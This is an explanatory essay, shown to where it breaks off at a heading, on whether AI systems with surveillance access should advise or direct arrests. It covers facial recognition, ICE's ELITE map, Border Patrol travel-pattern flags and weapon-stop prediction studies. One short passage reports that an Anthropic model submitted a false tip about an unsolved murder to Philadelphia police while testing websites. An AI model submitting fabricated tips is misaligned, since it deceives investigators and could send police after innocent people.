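# Should an AI system with access to police and state surveillance be allowed to direct arrests?

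## What does it mean for an AI system to direct an arrest?

Police forces and immigration agencies use software that searches camera footage, number plates, criminal records and location data, and then points officers towards a person, vehicle or place. Much of it is artificial intelligence (AI), meaning programs that learn patterns from large collections of data and turn new data into a match, a score or text. Officers still carry out the enforcement action, which is a stop, search, detention, raid or arrest. The system's contribution comes earlier, and it can be anything from a hint to something very close to an order. Whether governments should let an AI system direct enforcement actions, or only inform them, depends partly on what "direct" means.

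### From camera to courtroom

Live facial recognition, which police in England and Wales use to look for people in public places, shows the early steps. A camera on a police van or lamp post films passers-by. Software turns each face into a biometric template, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with the templates of people on a watchlist. The watchlist contains people the police want to find, including suspects and missing persons. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and if a score passes a threshold, the software sends officers an alert. Under the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for those forces, an alert means only that the score has passed the threshold, not that the two faces have been found to belong to the same person.

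Police choose the match threshold. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that a lower threshold produces more possible matches, so the system misses fewer wanted people but wrongly flags more people. Police have therefore judged how much error is acceptable before any officer looks at a picture.

An officer then compares the camera image with the watchlist image. The College of Policing calls this step adjudication, and expects the officer to allow for factors such as dim light, a head covering or the limits of the algorithm before deciding whether to approach. The approach may end in a conversation or an arrest. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, the police "never rely solely on a machine".

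From this point the officer needs lawful grounds. United States law requires reasonable suspicion for a brief stop, meaning specific facts suggesting that this particular person is involved in a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a stronger factual basis for believing that the person has committed an offence. A hunch satisfies neither standard. *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015) describes reasonable suspicion as a doctrine built on "small data", the few discrete facts that an officer knows or sees on the street.

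Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes a Kentucky case that illustrates the remaining steps. In August 2024 a man with a false Texas driving licence tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused, and the bank's cameras recorded the man's face. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still through facial recognition software, which linked it to a Facebook profile and to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Judging by the images in the court file, the two men had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair, but Kilmer accepted the match. He signed a criminal complaint saying that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that it matched the video, without mentioning that software had proposed the name. The complaint supported a warrant, and officers arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025. He stayed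 in custody until 24 January, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the other man presented the cheque.

Under the department's own policy, a facial recognition result was only a lead and could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Osorio sued, and a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, wrote that the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches and seizures, does not let a detective delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI. Meredith was ruling on the pleadings, before either side had produced evidence, so the account of Kilmer's conduct is still largely Osorio's. Osorio had already been arrested, extradited and jailed by the time a court examined what Kilmer had done with the match.

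### Five kinds of output

Facial recognition matches a face to someone on a watchlist, and other cameras do the same with number plates. An identity match is probably the easiest output to check, because an officer can compare the pictures and ask for identification.

Other software uses records of past crimes to estimate where and when the next ones are likely, and commanders move patrols accordingly. Van Brakel calls this predictive mapping in *Legal, Ethical, and Social Issues of AI and Law Enforcement in Europe*. European forces have mostly applied it to burglary. These forecasts don't identify anyone, and Lungu and Johnson (2026) point out in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* that they may have little bearing on who was involved in a new crime in the area. But when the software recommends a raid on a single address, there is almost no difference between naming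 a place and naming a person.

A risk score is a number or grade that estimates how likely a person is to offend or to come to harm. Los Angeles police assigned points for a violent criminal history, gang affiliation, earlier arrests with a handgun, and parole or probation, according to the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts. Being stopped by the police also added points, so a high score led to stops that raised it further. Van Brakel reports that Amsterdam police used an algorithm named ProKid+ to identify children up to the age of sixteen who might become "a risk". An officer who doubts a risk score can't check it the way they could check a face match, by looking at the face again, because the score concerns conduct that has not happened.

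Software can also flag unusual behaviour without a list of names. Tau and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, that the US Border Patrol runs an algorithm over number-plate records and flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Somebody has to define beforehand which travel patterns are suspicious. The agency has stopped people for driving on back roads, being in a rental car or making a short trip to the border region, all of which are legal.

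The newest output is prose from language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. Their text can enter the chain at either end, and at the beginning it can be a tip. Philadelphia police disclosed that a model from the AI company Anthropic had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test on randomly selected websites. The tip was written as if by someone who might have information. It ended up as spam and never reached investigators, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

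At the other end, a model can write up what officers saw and did. The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns* reports that a federal judge described body camera footage from Chicago in which an immigration agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it to write the narrative of a use-of-force report. That kind of report justifies an action after the event, but a probable cause statement has to justify holding someone, so using AI to write one can lead a court to release the suspect. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* reports that an Arizona court commissioner released a drink-driving suspect because the trooper's statement carried a note that an AI tool had assisted with it. The statement said the suspect had driven at over 100 miles per hour with open containers in the car.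 Nobody had shown any of this to be false, but the commissioner could not tell whose account he was reading.

### Right and wrong alerts

A false alert points to the wrong person or to an event that did not happen. In Baltimore in October 2025, an AI-enhanced camera identified a crisp packet in the pocket of 17-year-old Taki Allen as a gun. Officers drew their weapons, forced him to his knees and handcuffed him before finding the packet. Lungu and Johnson use the case to describe how people lose sight of the uncertainty in an alert as they pass it on. The software produces a probability, but once it has signalled a threat, people ask how to respond instead of how certain the prediction is.

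Three terms used in measuring such errors are easy to confuse. The College of Policing defines the false alert rate as the share of all people passing the camera who set off an alert but are not on the watchlist. The hit rate is the share of alerts, or of stops, that turn out to be correct. The base rate is the share of everyone examined who are what the system is looking for, such as people carrying a gun. A system can have a tiny false alert rate and still have a poor hit rate. If the base rate is very low, nearly everyone who passes is of no interest to the police, so even rare mistakes can outnumber the correct alerts. The hit rate is the more useful figure for an officer who has received an alert.

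### Advising, directing and de facto direction

An AI system advises on an arrest when officers must weigh its output with other evidence before acting. It directs an arrest when officers are under orders to follow its output. De facto direction lies between the two. The system officially only advises, but officers normally follow its output without checking it independently. They may override the system, which means making a decision that departs from its output, but they seldom do. They also act without corroboration, which is evidence from a source other than the output that links the person to an offence.

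Whether an AI system directs an arrest depends little on the software. Suppose a camera at a bus station matches a man to a photograph of someone the police want for robbery, and the system sends an alert to the phone of an officer named Hale.

Suppose Hale works in a town called Ashby. Her orders are to compare the pictures, talk to the man and look for something else that ties him to the robbery. His bus leaves in twenty minutes, and she faces no penalty if she lets him board it. Under these rules the system advises Hale, and she decides whether to arrest him.

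In Brill, the same alert directs the officer, because a standing order requires her to detain everyone the system flags and she faces a disciplinary hearing if she doesn't.

Corran's written orders are identical to Ashby's. But alerts arrive every few minutes, and the bus leaves in forty seconds. Officers must file a written justification when they let a flagged person go, but they file nothing when they detain one. Last spring the force suspended an officer who had released a man shortly before the man robbed a shop. Officers in Corran now detain whoever appears on the phone. This is de facto direction, and inspecting the software would not reveal it, because all three towns run the same program with the same threshold.

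The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has faced this puzzle in consumer credit. The German company SCHUFA supplies lenders with scores that estimate whether a person will repay. When a woman challenged the company after a lender refused her a loan, SCHUFA answered that it only sent information and that its partners made the decisions. The German court that heard her case observed that the score normally determines whether and how the lender will contract (CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023). The CJEU then held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it (*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*). Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders actually behave. The ruling concerns loans and does not settle what police may do, but its method of examining what the recipient does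 with the output, whatever the supplier calls it, also applies to arrests.

Officers who check every alert thoroughly will still follow most of them if most are right, so frequent agreement with the system does not prove de facto direction. The difference between checking and deferring shows when an alert is wrong. Kilmer's acceptance of a poor match looks like de facto direction, although one detective's conduct cannot establish what his department normally does. It is also uncertain whether a machine can occupy even an advisory role. English law requires officials who hold a discretionary power to exercise it themselves, and *Consciousness over Code* (Green, 2024) lists the advisory role among the questions for the courts.

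### What access to state surveillance adds

Unlike a camera with a watchlist, a system with access to state surveillance can combine many sources and produce outputs that no single source would support. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years observing and interviewing in the Los Angeles Police Department. Officers there had been searching separate databases for criminal records, number plates or traffic citations. A Palantir platform combined these records, and the department added data from outside policing, including toll passes, utility bills and repossession agencies. Brayne found that people could now enter the system without any police contact, simply because they were the sibling or co-worker of someone the police were interested in.

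Fused records also let police track people continuously. Brayne distinguishes query-based systems, which an officer searches, from alert-based systems, which notify an officer whenever new data meet conditions set in advance. Before automatic alerts, police knew where a person was at a given moment only if they were following the person, received a tip or met the person face to face. Plate readers record every car that passes, suspected or not, and an analyst can search past readings to find where a particular car usually spends the night.

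The larger change is that, with enough data, software can identify a suspect before anyone has reported a crime. In an ordinary investigation, someone reports a robbery and the police then look for the robber. *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) calls programs that search government data for individuals likely to be engaged in crime "automated suspicion algorithms", and argues that they intrude on a step of the legal analysis that only humans had performed before.

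In one example from Texas, Border Patrol agents knew that a Houston man, Alek Schott, had driven to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight and driven back. He had gone to a business meeting. At the agents' request, sheriff's deputies pulled him over, held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Tau and Burke report that officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because the stated reason, typically a minor traffic offence, conceals the tip. A court that reviews such a stop based on the officer's stated reason may never learn about the travel data.

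Fusion also makes corroboration harder to recognise. One Los Angeles detective told Brayne that he could see how many times other people had searched for a name, and reasoned that the police do not keep looking up someone who is doing nothing wrong. If an alert prompted those earlier searches, their number looks like independent evidence even though it results from the alert.

Most of these tools are narrow, and people still connect them. Someone compiles the watchlist, someone else sends the car, and an officer signs the complaint. Van Brakel quotes a prediction by the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues that "large portions of the law enforcement process may be automated". *Reimagining policing* describes agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, as a source of new capacities for both police and offenders. A more capable system could in principle plan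 a whole operation, choosing the targets, timing the raids and drafting the grounds for arrest. An officer might then receive only an address and a time, with no separate alert to weigh. Whether governments should let AI direct arrests is an open question both for the narrow tools police already have and for systems that could plan operations, and the answers may differ.

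## Where do machine outputs already send officers to people?

In the imaginary town of Brill, a standing order required officers to detain everyone the software flagged. As far as the public record shows, no such order applies to the real systems that came closest in 2025 and 2026. These systems give officers a face to compare, an apartment complex to watch or a car to pull over. They differ considerably in how much they leave officers to decide.

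### Live alerts and retrospective searches

Live facial recognition looks for people the police already want to find. Most passers-by set off no alert. An officer who gets an alert has the person in view and perhaps a minute to compare two pictures before the person walks out of sight.

Police use a retrospective search to identify someone in a picture, perhaps a still from a shop's camera. The software compares the face with a database of stored photographs and returns the most similar ones as candidates, usually in order of similarity. Unless the police set a minimum similarity score, the search returns candidates even when the person in the picture is not in the database. The top candidate is then the stranger who looks most like them. The Kentucky detective whose match put Alain Vizcay Osorio in jail had run a retrospective search.

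An officer responding to a live alert has to act quickly but can ask the person's name and check their documents, so a mistake may be corrected within minutes. A detective with a candidate from a retrospective search has days to find out whether that person was anywhere near the crime. If the detective doesn't check, the arresting officers are unlikely to catch the mistake, because they have a warrant naming the person and little reason to doubt it.

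Under the official rules, both kinds of search are only advisory. A live search is fairly close to advisory where officers actually compare the pictures and speak to the person first, although the alert still determines whom they approach out of everyone in the street. A retrospective search is advisory only if somebody investigates between the match and the warrant.

US immigration officers run the second kind of search on the street. With Mobile Fortify, a phone app, an officer from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) photographs a person and searches for similar faces among photographs already in the system. The officer has less time than a detective to check a match and, unlike with a watchlist, is not looking for a particular wanted person. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, launched a related app, Mobile Identify, that local police could use to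 look for immigrants on ICE's behalf. 404 Media later reported that the app had disappeared from Google's app store and that it was unclear whether the removal was temporary.

### ELITE, a map of possible targets

An officer has to be in front of somebody to use Mobile Fortify. ICE has another tool for deciding where to send officers. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony, describes an app from the data company Palantir that fills a map with people ICE might deport. The app's full name is Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement.

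Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes the map tool that ICE officers use. Selecting a point on the map opens a dossier with the person's name, date of birth, photograph and Alien Registration Number. The dossier also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for how likely the person is to be at the listed address, which officers use to decide whether the address is worth a visit. They can also draw a boundary around a neighbourhood to list everyone the map shows inside it, then filter the list by criminal history and other categories.

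The addresses come from several federal sources, including the Department of Health and Human Services, as part of a wider effort to pool records. According to the University of Michigan's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), ICE has built a large database from federal, state, local and commercial sources, and recently contracted for real-time number-plate data from Flock Safety, which has sold nearly 80,000 cameras across the country. ELITE is part of a larger Palantir case-management system, whose contract could be worth nearly $160 million, according to Biometric Update.

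The confidence score is easy to misread. A score of 95 means the person is very probably at the address. It does not measure whether they are in the country unlawfully, which an officer needs to know before arresting them.

Searching by area also makes the tool useful even when no individual score is high. Suppose officers draw a boundary around a block where the map shows 40 people, each with an accurate score of 50. About 20 of them should be there, so the block looks like a good place to wait, even though officers have only a 50% chance of finding the person they want at any single door. They will also meet neighbours, visitors and relatives who aren't on the map.

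Biometric Update suggests that the law encourages this way of working. A judge won't issue a warrant to search a home based on a likelihood score alone, but ICE mostly works without such warrants. Its officers carry administrative warrants, which immigration officials sign themselves, and make arrests on pavements, in car parks and in apartment courtyards. If officers wait outside for people to come out, no judge has to check the address data.

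Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, described the resulting encounters as "targeted enforcement". She told reporters that when officers are on a target, they may also ask people around that person who they are and have them validate their identity. Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, replied that officers still need a reason to suspect the particular person they stop, and that standing near an ICE operation is not a reason. Honig's objection seems right for anyone whose only connection with the operation is being nearby, and the word "targeted" is accurate only for the people on the map.

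ELITE's output is therefore advice to the official who plans an operation, but it can come close to an order for the officers who carry it out. The planner may ignore the map. If the planner uses it to pick the densest neighbourhood, the officers are ordered there, and the software has largely determined whom they will meet.

### The Woodburn operation

On 30 October 2025, ICE arrested more than 30 farmworkers in and around Woodburn, a largely Latino farming community in Oregon. One of them, a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, challenged her detention the same day, and her case has produced an unusually detailed public account of how officers use these tools. According to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard nine government witnesses, identified only by initials, over two days in December 2025. He set out his findings in an opinion of 27 February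 2026, which Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* covers in detail.

An officer testified that the team used "a newer app", Elite, which was "kind of like Google Maps" and plotted people with an "immigration nexus". The term could cover anyone who had ever dealt with the immigration authorities, including lawful immigrants who had since become citizens. The officer also testified that Elite's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

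A team of officers went to an apartment complex because of "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office. In a group chat, one officer called the site "target rich", meaning that several vehicles there had owners with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Officers read out number plates at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. They saw a man get into a white van, checked its plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van and stopped it without confirming that the driver was the owner. Que Onda Magazine reports that they detained seven people from the van.

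M-J-M-A- was among those arrested. An officer photographed her with Mobile Fortify, which returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person. The court noted that the officers knew only that she might match people whose photographs were already in the system, and that they would have needed fingerprints to be certain. The two different results are some evidence that at least one was wrong. A detective at a desk could have set both aside and looked for other records, but the officers already had M-J-M-A- in custody.

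ELITE's contribution is less clear. Que Onda Magazine reports testimony that officers used it to surveil the complex, but Biometric Update attributes the choice of site to the field office's "intelligence" and says only that ELITE "appears" to have guided where officers went. The plate checks and the target list, which led the team to the van, may not have involved ELITE. The claim that ELITE directed these arrests would therefore be too strong. Most of the selection came from a chain of databases that probably included ELITE.

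The officers also had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, one agent testified about his team. Columbia Gorge News reports that the wider Oregon operation targeted geographic areas rather than individuals, and the University of Washington links a jump in Oregon arrests in late 2025 to agents the government had brought to Portland from around the country. With a daily target, the Woodburn team could regard ELITE's leads as unreliable and still go where it showed the most leads, since a wrong entry on the map had little consequence for them. Warning officers that the software makes mistakes would not have helped much, because they already knew it did.

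Kasubhai found that ICE had been "casting dragnets" over towns where it expected to find agricultural workers. The officers had said they suspected smuggling or trafficking in the van, but he called those claims unfounded and pretextual. His legal ruling was narrower and concerned arrests without a warrant, which an immigration officer may make only with reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* summarises the opinion as finding that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that ICE had a practice in Oregon of making these arrests without judging whether the person was likely to escape. According to Courthouse News, Kasubhai wrote that officers copied and pasted their reasons or relied on information they had obtained after the arrest.

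The government disputes much of this. ICE denied any pattern or practice of warrantless arrests, as Dinan (2026) reported in The Washington Times, and DHS told Fox News that its operations follow the Constitution and federal law. Government lawyers also pointed to a January 2026 memo in which ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what was happening on the street.

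Most other evidence counts against ICE. Bartholomew (2025), in *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful*, reported that lawyers had reached only five of the people arrested in Woodburn, and that all five were freed after their detentions were declared unlawful. These five are not a random sample of the thirty or more people arrested, so we can't infer from their cases how many of the other arrests were lawful.

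The February injunction bars ICE from making warrantless civil arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent first finds probable cause that the person being arrested is likely to escape. Agents must also document the facts of each such arrest. The injunction does not restrict the software, so ICE may keep using ELITE to decide where its officers wait. The government has appealed. On 2 November 2026, according to Habeas Dockets, Kasubhai ruled that the defendants had "consistently failed to follow" the injunction. Two months earlier, he had allowed questions about documents and data that had gone missing from one of the agents.

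In Woodburn, machine outputs determined whom the officers pursued, and the officers did little to question them. They followed the van because of a plate match, without checking who was driving, and they kept holding M-J-M-A- even though two face searches gave inconsistent results. That looks like de facto direction, though the officers seem to have been influenced at least as much by their arrest target as by the machine. One operation also can't show what ICE teams normally do. The pattern Kasubhai found was that officers didn't assess whether people were likely to escape, and they could have skipped that step just as easily with a paper list.

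### Drivers whom the Border Patrol passes to local police

In Woodburn, the officers who consulted the databases also made the arrests. The US Border Patrol often splits the two jobs. Federal staff pick out a driver, and the stop is made by a local officer who may know little about why that driver was chosen.

The Associated Press investigation by Tau and Burke covered the first half of the process, including the algorithm that flags cars by their travel patterns. Some of the plate readers that feed the algorithm are hidden in roadwork drums and barrels, and the Border Patrol set its own criteria for what counts as suspicious. Biometric Update's *Border Patrol’s monitoring of US drivers raises privacy concerns* lists avoiding checkpoints among the patterns that attract attention. Besides its own cameras, the agency has had access to plate data from other agencies and private companies, according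 to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (September 2026) reports that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse people's financial activity along with other data and pass what they find to local police. The police then stop people who aren't suspected of a specific crime. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* cites a Military.com report that teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors reviewed financial records for "indicators of potential smuggling and criminal activity".

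The discovery came from the case of Kyle Olson, whom local police pulled over as he drove across Montana. The officers said they stopped him for an obstructed number plate. The New Republic reports that Olson later received a DHS document in which an agent on the Spokane team explained the thinking behind the stop. Prosecutors charged him with drink-driving. That charge has nothing to do with smuggling and doesn't show that his finances were a sound reason to single him out, though it can make the stop look like a success.

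Local officers rarely have trouble finding a lawful reason to stop a car. FIPA's *Takeaways from AP report on how Border Patrol monitors US drivers* mentions speeding, a missing turn signal and an air freshener that blocks the view. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hatches Creepy New Plot to Target Suspicious Drivers* reports that deputies who stopped Alek Schott, the Houston businessman whose overnight trip had caught the Border Patrol's attention, testified that the Texas traffic code has "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". It also describes WhatsApp groups where Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies swapped information about rental cars, social media profiles and home addresses, often in messages set to delete themselves.

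In another case, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped lorry driver Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at the Border Patrol's request. He was carrying packages and customers' payments to Brownsville. The San Antonio Observer reports that officers questioned him using plate-reader data, searched the lorry with Border Patrol agents and found no contraband.

US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the Associated Press that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Takeaways from AP report on how Border Patrol monitors US drivers*. That purpose is legitimate, and smugglers presumably favour some roads. Critics object mostly to the secrecy. Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency that such practices, without transparency and clear limits, set "a dangerous precedent for unchecked government power". The ACLU of Maine,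 a civil liberties group, points out that the public knows little about which movements count as suspicious or which algorithms the Border Patrol uses.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the programme works. Former officials told the Associated Press that the Border Patrol had tried to keep the plate readers out of court documents and police reports, and had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details about them. The cases that become public are therefore a skewed sample. The Schott and Gutierrez Lugo cases show that the flags can be wrong, but neither those cases nor the agency's general assurance shows how often.

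It isn't clear how much of the selecting a machine does. The Associated Press reported an algorithm that analyses travel patterns, but the predictive teams consist of people, and an analyst reading bank records may or may not start from a software alert. Either way, when the Border Patrol requests a stop, the driver has already been chosen and the officer looks for an offence, whereas in an ordinary traffic stop the officer sees an offence first and then decides to act on it.

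These stops are probably closer to directing than live facial recognition is, because a deputy with only a description of a car has no equivalent of the two pictures. The deputy can't check whether a stranger's journey or bank records are suspicious without seeing the data and knowing the criteria. A deputy may still decline the request, but how often that happens is unknown. After the stop, the deputy also decides whether to search the car and how long to hold the driver.

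### A tip that no agency asked for

Agencies choose what plate readers, ELITE and watchlists search for. The false tip about a Philadelphia murder, which the city's police attributed to an Anthropic model, did not come from a search that an agency had set up. It never reached an investigator, so it neither advised nor directed anybody. It had no similarity or address score to suggest that software had produced it, so a detective who read it would presumably have thought it came from a member of the public. People also send the police false tips, and a detective who looks for corroboration before acting has some protection against both kinds.

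## What is the case for letting a machine advise or direct officers?

The case for software begins with the fact that officers already decide whom to stop, and sometimes decide badly. If a machine can predict more accurately than officers which people are carrying weapons or which violent partners will attack again, ignoring it means more pointless stops and more attacks that police fail to prevent. A machine can also apply the same rule to everybody, work in seconds when a life is at risk, spot a fugitive in a crowd, and leave a record, which a hunch does not. Someone who favours letting the machine direct officers would add that if it is more accurate, an officer who overrides it will usually make things worse, so officers should have to follow it.

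### Fewer stops, nearly as many weapons

Between 2008 and 2012, New York's police recorded 2.9 million stops under their stop-and-frisk policy. An officer who reasonably suspected a crime could stop someone in the street, and pat down their outer clothing if they seemed to be armed. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, studied the roughly 760,000 stops in which the officer reported suspecting criminal possession of a weapon. Success is easy to judge in these stops because the officer either found a weapon or didn't.

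The researchers built a statistical model that estimates the chance of finding a weapon from what the officer could have known beforehand. Its inputs include the time and place, the person's sex, race, age and build, the reasons for suspicion that the officer ticked on a form, and how often nearby weapon stops had turned up a weapon the year before. They fitted the model to about 300,000 stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on 288,158 stops from the next two years. When comparing a stop that produced a weapon with one that didn't, the model ranked the first higher about 83% of the time.

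Officers found a weapon in only 3% of the test stops. For 43% of the test stops, the model's predicted chance of finding one was below 1%. Goel and colleagues then ranked the stops by predicted chance and calculated how many of the weapons police would have found by making only the highest-ranked stops. The last column below follows from the 3% average.

| Share of stops made, best first | Share of weapons found | Approximate hit rate |
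|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 58% | 17% |
| 50% | 87% | 5% |
| 58% | 90% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 3% |

Police could therefore have made about 17,000 stops instead of 288,000 and still found half the weapons. Even among these top 6% of stops, about three people in four had no weapon. Police would also have missed the other half of the weapons, so somebody has to decide how many fruitless stops a weapon is worth. Between 2008 and 2012, 77% of the weapons found were knives and 12% were guns. In a separate analysis of guns, police would have needed to make the top 12% of stops to recover most of them.

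An officer can't evaluate a model with thousands of terms on a street corner, so the researchers reduced it to a sum. A suspicious object counts three points, a suspicious bulge one point, and the sights and sounds of criminal activity one point. The officer makes the stop only if the total reaches a threshold for the area. This rule finds half the weapons with 8% of the stops, almost as good as the full model. "Furtive movements", one of the reasons on the form, earns no points. Much of the gain is apparently possible without an AI system on the street, let alone one with access to state surveillance, although finding the rule took a statistical analysis.

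New York's officers also improved without the model. In 2013, courts ruled against the police and the city elected a mayor who opposed the policy. In the last four months of that year, officers made 3,985 weapon stops, down from 33,683 in the same months of 2012, and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimate that if the model had chosen the same number of stops, the hit rate would have been 17%. The model's advantage is still sizeable, but officers closed more than half the gap themselves when they had to make fewer stops, so a machine should have to outperform the officers of late 2013.

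### Why a simulation is not a trial

In a retrospective simulation, Goel and colleagues calculated what police would have found if they had skipped some of their past stops. No officer received the model's advice. In a trial, researchers would give the advice to some officers and not others, preferably at random, and compare what the two groups did.

The records contain outcomes only for people whom officers stopped. Suppose two men leave a station at midnight and an officer stops the one with a bulge in his jacket. The form will show whether the officer found a knife on him. There will be no record of what the other man had in his bag, so if a model gives him a high score, the records can't show whether it is right. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) points out that the people stopped in New York also differ systematically from the city's population,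 partly because police patrolled some precincts more heavily than others.

Even when police stop someone, their records do not always show whether that person was armed. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes another weapons model built on New York data. The researchers trained it only on stops where the officer frisked the person, because someone who carried a gun but was not frisked would appear unarmed in the data. Officers frisked people in 56% of all stops.

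Goel and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using their model only to cancel stops. The officer first decides, in the usual way, whom she might stop, and only then checks the score. They call the first step critical because a model trained on people whom officers found suspicious may not work for everyone else.

Officers filled in the New York forms after each stop, and Goel and colleagues cite evidence that they followed "scripts of suspicion" in doing so. An officer who has just found a knife may be readier to tick "suspicious object", which would make that reason look more predictive in the records than it is on the street. Once officers know that a suspicious object is worth three points, they may also start seeing suspicious objects more often. Goel and colleagues expect that the model would need periodic updating as officers' behaviour changed.

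People who carry weapons could adapt too. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that stops may deter people from carrying weapons even when officers find nothing. If so, cutting 94% of the stops would weaken that deterrent, and a count of recovered weapons wouldn't capture the effect. They reply that officers gave suspicion of a weapon as their reason for the stops, and that an effective stop can still be unlawful. This is a good answer to a police force defending its old practice, but it doesn't establish how much crime would follow from making fewer stops.

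The simulation is much stronger as a criticism of what officers did than as a forecast of what they would do with a machine. The estimate that 43% of weapon stops had almost no chance of finding a weapon is about stops that took place, so it doesn't depend on how anyone would respond to a score.

### Predicting who will be attacked

Officers' judgement looks even weaker in domestic-abuse cases. British police who attend these calls grade the risk of further harm using a standard set of questions called DASH. *Dashing Hopes?* (2019) found that officers' predictions based on DASH were "little better than random". A statistical model that used the same answers did only modestly better, so the problem seems to lie in the questions as well as the officers' judgement.

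Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, worked with Greater Manchester Police, which serves about three million people. They aimed to predict whether a domestic-abuse call would be followed within 12 months by another call about an incident with serious violence or a sexual offence. Grogger (2024) describes the data as covering all domestic-abuse calls and the criminal and abuse histories of the people involved.

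The Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the London School of Economics, reports that 16,203 domestic-abuse cases included 1,917 repeat attacks. The DASH assessment had not marked the perpetrator as high risk in 1,702 of those attacks. Machine-learning models that used criminal histories could have identified up to 1,234 of these missed attacks.

DASH caught about one repeat attack in nine, so this would be a very large improvement. But a model that flagged everyone would catch every attack, so we also need to know how many people it flags wrongly. The Manchester researchers expected false positives and suggested using criminal histories to decide which calls should come first, then a more sensitive assessment to separate the true positives from the false ones. The outcome also depends on someone calling the police again, so the data can't distinguish a victim who is too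 frightened to call from one who is safe.

Grogger distinguishes how well risk assessment predicts from whether it protects people. The figures above concern prediction. A better prediction protects people only if the police have a useful way to act on it.

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, used police records of arrests and victimisation for almost 644,000 people in Chicago to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. They report that almost 17% of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk were shot in that period, a rate 106 times that of the average Chicagoan. The demographic make-up of the predicted victims almost exactly matched that of the actual victims. This somewhat eases the worry that police data exaggerate the risk for groups the police deal with most.

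This is impressive accuracy for such a rare event, but about 415 of the 500 were not shot. The score would not be a reason to arrest any of the 500, because being likely to get shot is not an offence. Heller and colleagues see legal, ethical and practical barriers to using the predictions to target law enforcement, and propose using them to offer social services instead. They calculate that predictions this accurate would justify spending up to $190,900 per person on a programme that halved the chance of being shot.

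Offering a social worker's help to someone who was never going to be shot wastes some money, but a police raid on that person's home harms him. So 17% can be ample for offering help and far too low for a raid. The Chicago study is good evidence that machines can find people at risk, but the paper does not treat this as a case for sending police after them.

### When minutes matter

Better predictions are most useful when police have more calls than cars to send. The Centre for Economic Performance reports that victims or witnesses are more likely to name a suspect when police respond faster, and that victims of domestic abuse are more likely to withdraw their statements when police workload rises. These findings don't come from tests of AI, but they suggest that software could help by checking both parties' histories in a second or two and moving the most dangerous call to the front of the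 queue.

Letting a machine send officers to an address is easier to defend than letting it direct an arrest. Controllers already order officers to go to addresses, and nobody wants an officer to look for corroboration before setting off while someone is being attacked. Going to a door is also not a stop, a search or an arrest.

The argument from speed gets weaker once the officers arrive. In Baltimore, officers handcuffed Taki Allen because a camera had identified his crisp packet as a gun. Someone had to respond to a possible gun near a school-age boy, but a closer look at the image might have spared him. A machine could send officers to the scene and still leave the decision to detain to them, because they can see and hear things there that the software had no access to. An emergency might justify detaining someone before anyone has checked everything, but that doesn't mean the machine's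 output should determine whether officers detain them.

### Finding people the police already want

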